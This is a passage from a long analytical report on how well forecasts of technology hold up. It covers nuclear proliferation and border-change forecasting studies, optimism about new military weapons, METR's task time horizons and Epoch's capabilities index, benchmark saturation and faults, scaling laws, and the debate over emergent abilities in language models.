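| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Forecasts in both subjects were less accurate at longer range, but at 25 years they still beat predictions based on the average rate. Measured against that rate, the nuclear specialists' skill score fell from about 0.67 at 10 years to 0.5 at 25. On borders, the score fell from about 0.36 to 0.12 over the same interval, and specialists did no better than generalists.

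Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues replied to commentators in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), where they looked only at how well forecasters ranked the cases. "Meliorism" is their name for the view that some long-range forecasting works. Their measure is the chance that forecasters gave a higher probability to a case that happened than to one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The nuclear specialists scored 0.98 at 5 years and 0.97 at 25, while the generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups fell from about 0.86 to 0.75.

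Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, attributes the difference to how regular the causes are. A country that wants a bomb needs certain technical means and a strong enough motive, and a specialist can learn to look for both. Borders change for many local reasons, and few people are experts on all of Sudan, Quebec and Kosovo. Treisman argues that expertise helps most when a process is regular enough to learn but not so regular that everyone can see the pattern. He also thinks long-range forecasts are sometimes easier than short-range ones, citing the effect of economic development on democracy.

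Etel Solingen suggests that the generalists relied too much on a popular theory in which any threatened country that can build a nuclear bomb eventually will. The forecasts partly fit this explanation. The generalists gave Saudi Arabia a 14% chance of getting nuclear weapons within 25 years and Japan 10%, while the specialists gave them 6% and 5%. For the three countries that did get nuclear weapons, the specialists gave probabilities of 71 to 75%, while the generalists gave 51 to 54%. But the specialists also gave Iran 52%, slightly more than the generalists did.

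Paul Poast objects that a probability alone is of limited use to a government, which would rather know how much tightening or relaxing sanctions would change the chance of an Iranian bomb. The study did not include questions of that kind.

The results rest on very few events. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a government that acted whenever a specialist's five-year probability reached 30% would have caught 82% of proliferation cases, with false alarms in 4% of the others. But Pakistan was the only country that went nuclear within five years of a survey, so the 82% means that nine of 11 specialists were right about one country. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge this and other weaknesses. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and the scale had no values between zero and 10%, which left 65% of answers at zero. The researchers also picked slow-moving subjects to give long-range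 forecasters a fair chance.

The study suggests that long-range forecasts about weapons are most likely to be accurate when the technology has a few demanding requirements that outsiders can watch for, as a nuclear-powered submarine fleet does. A weapon that a small group could assemble from cheap commercial parts can be developed in many ways, so forecasting it is more like forecasting a border change.

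### Predicting the next jump

Near-term forecasts can also be difficult, even though accuracy falls with distance. In an October 2026 preprint, *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong tried to predict jumps in the performance of electronic components only a year or so ahead. They used about 1.74 million product listings from two distributors' catalogues. For each measure of performance, such as memory speed, they tracked the level that only the best 1% of products reached, and counted an advance whenever the record rose by more than about 26% from one observation to the next.

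They first examined 29 measures closely and found that progress came in bursts. Of 63 episodes of advance, 49 (78%) lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first jump accounted for an average of 79% of the total improvement on a logarithmic scale.

Both numbers are less striking than they look. A period that has to start with a large jump will usually have most of its gain at the start. In a wider set of 204 measures, advances occurred in about 11% of the yearly observations. If advances came at random at that rate, about 89% of episodes would last a single year, which is more than the 78% that M'Hamdi and Jeong found. Their evidence shows that large jumps are rare, but not that they follow a special pattern.

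The forecasting test is more useful. M'Hamdi and Jeong trained a statistical model on earlier years to predict which of the 204 measures would advance the following year, and repeated this for each year from 2005 to 2023. One version used four facts about each measure's history, such as how fast it had recently improved. The other added 20 market indicators, including competition between manufacturers and the spread of products below the record.

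The extra information made the forecasts worse. The ranking score fell in 15 of the 19 years, by an average of 0.042 across all 19 (95% interval 0.015 to 0.074). The larger model was also overconfident. When it gave an advance a 30 to 40% chance, the advance followed only 10% of the time.

Even the simpler model was not much use, although the industry had excellent records and the forecasts were for the shortest horizon. Its Brier score was 0.098, about what someone would have scored by giving every measure an 11% chance every year, although that person would have needed to know the average rate in advance.

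This is compatible with the smooth long-run trends that Farmer and Lafond measured. Many jumps over 20 years can add up to a fairly steady average even if nobody can say which year the next one will come. That average is enough for planning a research budget, but it is less help to a navy that would be in trouble as soon as one sensor passed a certain sensitivity. The study of these jumps covers commercial parts and does not test long horizons. It also lacks data on prices, sales and what customers wanted, which might have made the jumps easier to predict.

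### Optimism about new weapons

Armed forces often get their forecasts about new weapons from people who want to build them. In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2026), Lin argues that the American military has repeatedly expected too much of new technology in the short run.

Missile defence is his oldest example. In 1961, the Army's research director told Congress that no competent technical person he knew questioned any part of the Nike Zeus interceptor. In 1966, the Secretary of the Army said that all the major engineering problems with the interceptor's successor had been solved. The United States opened one operational site in 1975, then shut it within months because of its cost and doubts about whether it could stop a large attack.

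The Navy spent about $500 million over 15 years on an electromagnetic rail gun, which officials and contractors called revolutionary. It fired projectiles at the promised speeds in tests, but the barrel wore out quickly and ships could not easily supply enough power. The Navy cancelled it in 2021.

The airborne laser failed for a different reason. The plan was to mount a laser on a modified Boeing 747 and shoot down missiles just after launch. A Secretary of the Air Force suggested it might belong with the atomic bomb and the microchip among innovations that change how wars are fought. Robert Gates, a later Secretary of Defense, pointed out that the system would require a fleet of 747s circling slowly inside enemy airspace. The Pentagon put the aircraft into storage in 2011.

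Lin gives several reasons for the pattern. People underestimate how long their own projects will take and look for evidence that they are right. The American military admires a "can-do" attitude. The services compete for money, and a programme manager who gives a cautious estimate may lose funding to a less cautious one. Only the last reason is deliberate, so punishing dishonest estimates would not be enough.

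He thinks forecasters are sometimes too pessimistic. He cites futurist Roy Amara's law that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. GPS had many doubters in the 1970s, and the government's auditors complained in 1977 that its future users had not established a need for it. Portable receivers still weighed eight kilograms at the start of the 1991 Gulf War, but the American military now worries that it depends on GPS too much.

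Lin picked these cases because they illustrate his argument, so they can't show how often officials are too optimistic. If the bias were general, forecast dates would usually be too early, but Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. Both findings can be true, because most of the people in Lin's examples were promoting a programme, and independent forecasters have less reason to be optimistic. In that case, planners have most reason to doubt dates that come from the organisation asking for the money. Lin's cases also involve American officials forecasting American weapons, so they are weak evidence of how well those officials judge a rival's.

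### The threats that nobody listed

Failing to forecast a threat is the worst kind of error in this field, because it leaves a force with no defence and no plan to build one. The National Research Council says the whole purpose of predicting technology is to reduce surprise. Yet when its committee reviewed existing forecasting systems, it found that one had mostly kept to well-understood technologies and paid too little attention to wild cards.

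Measuring omissions requires a list of the important technologies that arrived, drawn up without looking at the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster names ten technologies and eight arrive, which is 80% accuracy. If 40 important technologies arrived in the same period, including those eight, the forecaster missed 32. Neither the 76% nor the 14% reflects such misses.

Tetlock's nuclear study comes closer because the number of countries is limited and the researchers could list nearly all the plausible candidates. Tetlock and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 2%, but this is the share of all low forecasts that turned out wrong, and most low forecasts were about countries that were never likely to build a bomb. Specialists made 75 judgements about countries that did go nuclear within the stated period, and 18 of these were below 50%, so by that count they missed about a quarter. The miss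 rate for technology could be much higher because there is no complete list of possible weapons.

The scoring rule can make this problem better or worse. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for catastrophic events, which is −ln(p) when the event happens. If a forecaster gives a disaster a 5% chance and it happens, the Brier score is 0.90, not much better than the 1.00 for a forecast of 0.1%. The logarithmic score more than doubles between those two forecasts, from 3.0 to 6.9, so forecasters who expect it have a strong reason not to dismiss a small risk as zero. Neither score helps with a threat that no question covers.

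O'Hanlon made this kind of omission when he missed the computer vulnerabilities. Lin describes an earlier case, when American planners foresaw their own weapon but not how soon their opponent would have it. In the early 1970s, the United States deployed missiles carrying several warheads that could each hit a separate target. Policymakers assumed that others would need a generation to match American skill in making warheads small, and in 1971 the Secretary of Defense called the technology the last frontier of American advantage in strategic nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union soon built its own version and put it on larger missiles that could carry more warheads. Each country could then destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own, which gave both a reason to strike first in a crisis.

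## How far measured trends in AI progress can be extended

In the records that Fye and colleagues checked, forecasts based on numbers did better than forecasts based on opinion, and Albright advised looking for steady trends. AI now has such trends. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) into a single index. People who think AI progress can be forecast rely mainly on these two series.

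Both groups were trying to solve the problem that benchmarks soon stop measuring AI progress. Models usually fail a new benchmark at first, but within a few years or even months they get nearly everything right. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can forecast benchmark scores for the AI of 2035, because nobody has built a benchmark hard enough to challenge that AI.

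### How METR measures a task time horizon

METR measures AI ability by how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, defines a model's 50% task time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as the length of each task, and these lengths range from seconds to more than 16 hours. An AI agent, a model with tools for tasks such as running code, then tries each task six times, and software marks the results.

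METR then fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that this is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, which can be written as

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(human time)

where p is the chance of success, and a and b are numbers fitted to the agent's results. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the 50% task time horizon is the length at which the right side is zero too. If b is 0.7, each doubling of the length roughly halves the odds of success. A model with a 50% task time horizon of two hours would then have a 33% chance on a four-hour task, 67% on a one-hour task and 80% on a half-hour task.

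The curve describes an average over many tasks. METR examined the results of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A 12-hour task time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long an AI system can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete. The people METR hires are new to each project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

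| Model | Date | 50% task time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
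| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 (when METR added it) | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The first five rows come from a table METR (2026) published in January. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and those for Claude Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, so the last two rows are not strictly comparable with the others.

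### How Epoch joins benchmarks into one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind Epoch's Capabilities Index. They give each model a capability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, which is how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the actual scores, which in this case were 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

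Epoch sets the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older and fairly easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. On an imaginary harder benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2, the predicted scores are 6% and 33%. If enough models are tested on both benchmarks, Epoch can use their scores to put the two benchmarks on the same scale, and then compare a model tested only on easy benchmarks with one tested only on hard ones.

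Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch publishes the index on a different scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scores 167 on that scale, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that a gain of about five points on the index corresponds to a doubling of the 80% task time horizon. By that rule, the 17 points gained in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra equal 3.4 doublings, or about one every four months. But METR's values are unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody has been able to check the rule for the most capable models.

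A single index value can't capture everything a model does. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark than their index values predicted, and lower on one that uses images. The method still predicted most scores fairly well where it had enough data.

### Why the trends look reliable

METR found that the task time horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. For models up to March 2025, a constant doubling time fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. METR later found similar exponential growth in other fields, although the task time horizons differed.

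Epoch's index agrees quite well with METR's results. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models that METR had measured to estimate how capability relates to the task time horizon, and tested the relation on the rest. It accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Under this relation, a capability gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to the time horizon doubling about every four months. The agreement is only partly an independent check, because both series consist mostly of self-contained tasks whose answers are easy to mark.

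Ho and colleagues also give a reason to expect the growth to continue. Models improve partly because companies use more training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and partly because researchers find better methods. They estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a sixth each year. If companies stopped increasing training compute, the index would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half its usual rate. This estimate is rough (the range is 0.1 to 0.5) because it depends on three families of models, all from Meta.

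The trends have also been tested over short periods. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a task time horizon of about an hour in February 2025. Extending the 196-day doubling time from there would have given a forecast of 3.6 hours for February 2026, when METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. That forecast would have been too low by a factor of more than three, and below METR's interval for the estimate. But METR had noted in its 2025 paper that growth might have sped up in 2024. A four-month doubling time would have given 8 hours, which is inside the interval.

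Epoch's trend did better on a similar test. Ho and colleagues found that extending it from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's models. They chose that date because it was especially unfavourable to the forecast. OpenAI was about to introduce reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and this was a real change in method.

People close to the measurements have also underestimated progress. A METR employee writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the older trend predicted a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. By May of that year, METR had measured a model at 16 hours or more.

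One year ahead, the simple forecasts got the direction right and the size roughly right. M'Hamdi and Jeong did less well with electronic parts, but they had the harder task of predicting which of 204 measures would jump next.

### An example of extending the trend

METR's January table gives a doubling time of 196 days when the trend is fitted to all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The table below starts with Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in February 2026 and extends the trend at each rate. It illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast.

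| Years after February 2026 | Doubling every 196 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 hours | 83 hours | 210 hours |
| 2 | 160 hours | 570 hours | 3,500 hours |
| 3 | 580 hours | 3,900 hours | 60,000 hours |
| 5 | 7,600 hours | 190,000 hours | 18 million hours |

If a year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, the task time horizon after three years is about 3.5 months of work at the slowest rate, 2 years at the middle rate and 30 years at the fastest. The horizon at the fastest rate is about five times the horizon at the slowest after one year, 100 times after three and more than 2,000 times after five.

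The forecast is still uncertain after choosing one of the three periods. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time at the middle rate, and that alone produces three-year results from about 1,300 to 14,000 hours. It gives no interval for the fastest rate. The starting point is also uncertain, because the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

METR's May 2026 result for Claude Mythos Preview can't show which rate is right. Three months of growth from 12 hours would give about 16 hours at the slowest rate and 24 at the fastest, and both are well inside that model's interval.

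The fastest rate may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post, argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027 because of limits on spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could increase this spending very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but they can't once it is a large part. On the other hand, AI may speed up the research itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

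Even the apparent speed-up in 2024 is uncertain. Ho and colleagues found that the slope of Epoch's trend roughly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, but their method also found a speed-up 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none. METR's data suggest a change at about the same time, which makes a false alarm less likely.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason for caution about the recent rate. Fithian re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although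 both are tenfold increases.

METR estimated that GPT-4o, a leading model of early 2024, had a task time horizon of about 5 minutes, so the 89-day rate includes growth through the range where gains came easily. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, both well past 30 minutes, the horizon rose from 121 to 320 minutes in about seven months, doubling roughly every five months. Two models with wide intervals are weak evidence, but they suggest that the fastest column is a poor central estimate.

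### When models outgrow the tests

A trend is only useful if someone can keep measuring it. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there was little evidence of where its limit was. As a result, the top of the model's confidence interval is more than five times the central estimate. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

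In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Yet METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger set as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours, according to Metavert. Even at the slowest rate in the example, the measurement would rise from 12 hours to 16 in less than three months.

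Harder tasks are slow and expensive to prepare. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Timing three people on each of ten 580-hour tasks would take 17,400 hours of skilled work, or nearly nine years for one person. Each attempt would last about three and a half months, during which the models' task time horizon would more than double at the fastest rate. Estimates are cheaper, but they make the upper end of the scale less trustworthy.

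Some errors in the human times matter more than others. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR got its times from a small and biased group of people. If those people took three times as long as they should have on every task, every task time horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would still be right. The trend would be wrong only if the proportional error changed with task length, which could easily happen when most of the short tasks have measured times and most of the long ones have estimates.

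METR released new results in November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new test includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The new tasks make further measurement possible, but they also mean that the test has changed again partway through the series.

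Models have approached the maximum score on other benchmarks even faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) gives a best score of about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra 14 months later. The two scores come from different versions of the benchmark. Epoch found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026, which reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43.

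Nobody could have forecast this rise from the early scores alone. When every model scores close to zero, it is hard to tell whether the problems are slightly or far too difficult. Ho and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the hardest benchmarks were still well beyond the best models, but warned that, for this reason, their method probably overestimated the difficulty of new benchmarks. Scores close to 100% also make it hard to tell how much further a model has advanced.

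SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, has faults that distort scores in both directions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. These faulty problems are about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved everything correctly might score no more than about 84%. Its progress would then seem to have stopped. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores without improving their ability. When Ho and colleagues tried to predict METR's task time horizons from this benchmark alone, their predictions were worse than guessing the average.

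### Changing tests in the middle of a trend

For much the same models, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 165 days since 2023 on its old set of tasks and every 131 days on its new one. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. The confidence intervals for the two doubling times overlap, and METR thinks the new set is better. But extending the trend for three years from a time horizon of 12 hours gives about 1,200 hours at the old rate and 3,900 at the new one.

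The software that runs the tests also affects the estimates, though less. When METR switched from its own system to the UK AI Security Institute's, with the tasks unchanged, the estimate for GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes. These differences are within the estimates' uncertainty intervals, and METR found only a small effect overall.

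In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but concluded that the public record could not support dated forecasts without strong extra assumptions. The paper is a single-author preprint with a cutoff of 12 August 2026. It covers 62 systems that Costa selected, not every important release.

Costa compared seven models that METR had measured with both versions of its test. He found that each doubling of the task time horizon on the old version equalled about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. It would have equalled one doubling if the new version had changed every model's horizon by the same proportion. At 1.2, a model with eight times another's horizon on the old version would have about twelve times the other's horizon on the new one. Growth rates from the two versions therefore need to be converted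 before they are used in the same calculation. Seven models are very few for estimating the conversion, and Costa's method ignores the error in the old measurements.

A forecast that joins two benchmarks can also depend on whether the forecaster compares scores as raw percentages or as log-odds, and either choice is defensible. Costa compared the scores of six models on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In raw percentages, a one-point difference on MMLU matched a 1.3-point difference on MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, differences on the two benchmarks were almost equal.

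Costa also found that only seven of the 62 systems had both a known training compute and a METR task time horizon. A forecaster who wants to predict capability from compute, instead of extending a trend over time, needs both numbers for the same systems. Training compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all of those from 2026, because companies often keep it secret. None of the 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had a task time horizon in his data. Part of this gap is probably due to Costa's use of the second version of METR's test, since METR's log lists results on the first version for several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

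METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, or 73%. A flaw in how METR chooses or scores tasks could affect all 52 in the same way, so they are weaker evidence than 52 independent confirmations. Costa wants forecasters to state which version of which test they mean and to include changes of test in their uncertainty, but he does not conclude that forecasting AI is impossible. He also suggests that test makers run 23 to 31 systems on both the old and new versions of a test so they can detect a 10% change of scale.

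### Test results and ordinary work

Naam thinks the trends measure the wrong thing. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for AI agents on real internal research tasks. Naam uses these rates to calculate an 80% task time horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and broken tools, and 9 minutes at Google. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% time horizon of 4 hours. Estimates from Epoch's index are higher still, at 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one.

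Some of this gap comes from how people estimate human time. METR's tasks take newcomers much longer than they would take experts in the same area, up to ten times as long according to Naam. A correction of that size would still leave the index estimates three or four times too high. The rest of the gap may arise because METR's tasks are self-contained and software can mark them, while real work often has unclear goals and depends on other people. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

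Naam also argues that real performance is growing much more slowly than the test trends imply, at least at 80% reliability. The published success rates are more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March did on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's slowest rate. The figures are OpenAI's own estimates, and researchers may have changed the kind of work they gave to agents as they learned what worked.

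The agents' success also varied with the kind of work. In OpenAI's breakdown, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

METR's November results show how uneven progress can be. In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works well when software can check an answer, as in mathematics and coding, but it is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. Improvement on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence of improvement on work that depends on judgement.

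### What the trend supports over one, two and five years

Over one or two years, the trends are good enough to support a range. In the example, the three rates give a task time horizon of 44 to 210 hours in February 2027 and 160 to 3,500 hours a year later. The full uncertainty is greater, because these figures leave out the error in the starting point. But a planner who assumed that models would stay at their February 2026 level would contradict every version of the trend. Even if the doubling time rose to twice the longest of METR's three, the time horizon would still grow about sevenfold in three years.

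In Farmer and Lafond's formula, forecast errors grow faster when the record is short, and the record since the 2024 speed-up is only about two years long. If the typical error after one year is a factor of 3, roughly the size of the miss between February 2025 and February 2026, the formula gives a factor of about 6 after two years and about 40 after five. These figures assume that the underlying rate does not change again, and the five-year figure would apply to models far beyond anything METR can currently test.

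In a three-year forecast, Ho and colleagues extended Epoch's trend to October 2028 and converted the result into a task time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that interval is more than 11 times the bottom, even though the interval does not allow for a change in the trend. Under the same conversion, continuing at the faster rate of progress seen since April 2024 would give a time horizon after three years about 40 times as long as returning to the earlier rate.

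Five years is still a short horizon, and most defence programmes take longer than that to field a weapon. If the causes of the growth continue, the trend gives reason to expect that models will be much better at long, checkable software tasks within that time. It does not show when any particular threat will arrive, partly because forecasters cannot tell from a score which abilities will come with it.

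## Why training trends do not show which abilities will appear

Before developers train a new language model, they can forecast quite accurately how well it will predict text. In the main stage of training, a model repeatedly guesses the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The error on each guess, also called the loss, is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives an error of 0.69, and 90% gives 0.11. A scaling law describes how the average error falls as developers use more training compute:

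L(C) = a + b × C^(−c)

L is the average error and C is the training compute. The constant a is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict every word people will write. Developers estimate a, b and c from small training runs, then use the formula to forecast the error of large ones. If c were 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute would remove about 11% of the error above a.

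In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) wrote that these laws make building a model more like ordinary engineering, because a company can calculate what a given result will cost. They also warned that the laws don't show what the model will be able to do. The laws predict an average across all kinds of text, and any single task is a tiny part of that average. They compared this to weather, which is easier to predict as an average for a season than for a particular day.

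A model can learn a good deal of arithmetic while its average error over all text barely falls. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum. If the probability the model gives the right digit rose from 14% to 90%, its average error would fall by only about 0.0002. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also points out that two models can have the same average error but different abilities, because their errors fall on different tokens.

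### How a steady gain becomes a jump

Even if a model improves steadily at each part of a task, its success at the whole task can rise abruptly. If a task has 30 steps that must all be right, and the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, then its chance of completing the task is p³⁰.

| Chance that each step is right | Average number of steps right | Chance that all 30 are right |
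|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 27 | 4% |
| 95% | 28.5 | 21% |
| 98% | 29.4 | 55% |
| 99% | 29.7 | 74% |

From the first row to the last, the average number of correct steps rises by less than a quarter, but the chance of completing the task rises about 600-fold. Someone who gave the weakest model 100 attempts would most likely see it fail every time and might conclude that it had no ability. Real steps are not fully independent, and a model that can find and fix its own mistakes would do better than the table shows.

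*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports how nineteen models scored on a test of multi-step reasoning. Scores stayed near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, then rose sharply. For each step of the problems, the researchers fitted a trend to all but the five best models. The trends correctly predicted how those five would do at every intermediate step, but not at the last one. The last step in the problems they analysed was a simple division, so they think errors had accumulated over the earlier steps. A forecaster would have had no warning of the jump from final answers alone, but could have seen the models improving by checking the intermediate steps.

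### The dispute over emergent abilities

Ganguli and colleagues' best-known example of a surprising ability is three-digit addition by GPT-3, a model that OpenAI trained in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the version with 175 billion got 80%.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of similar cases. It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and argues that nobody could predict such abilities by extending the results of small models. In one case, a test of whether a model understands a word in its context, the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when shown a single example. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's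 PaLM later beat chance without the major design changes they had proposed, using about eight times as much training compute. Even GPT-3's developers had mistaken a failure at one scale for a limit of the design.

The model size at which an ability appears can also change. Wei and colleagues noted that better training data might make an ability appear in a smaller model. One early method of training models to follow instructions harmed the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at about 100 billion. But another team soon got similar behaviour from smaller models of a different design.

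Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came mainly from how researchers scored the tests. Their argument uses the same arithmetic as the 30-step example. If a model gives the correct token probability p, its error on that token is −ln(p), so its chance of getting 30 tokens right in a row is about e^(−30 × error). A smooth fall in the error therefore produces a steep rise in the share of perfect answers.

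"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how the ability is measured. GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly when it was scored by the number of wrong tokens in each answer instead of by whether the whole answer was right. Under the strict rule but with many more problems, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two of the 39 main metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. The paper also created a jump on purpose. An image model improved steadily at recognising single handwritten digits, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when it got credit only for getting a whole set of digits right.

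The reply is convincing for arithmetic, but less so for multiple-choice tests, where Schaeffer and colleagues removed the jumps by switching to the Brier score. Du, Zeng and colleagues object in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that a Brier score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. On a test with four options per question and right answers spread evenly among them, a model that is always certain of option A averages 1.5 on Brier's original scale, where lower is better. A model that always gives each option 25% averages 0.75, which is much better even though both models are only guessing.

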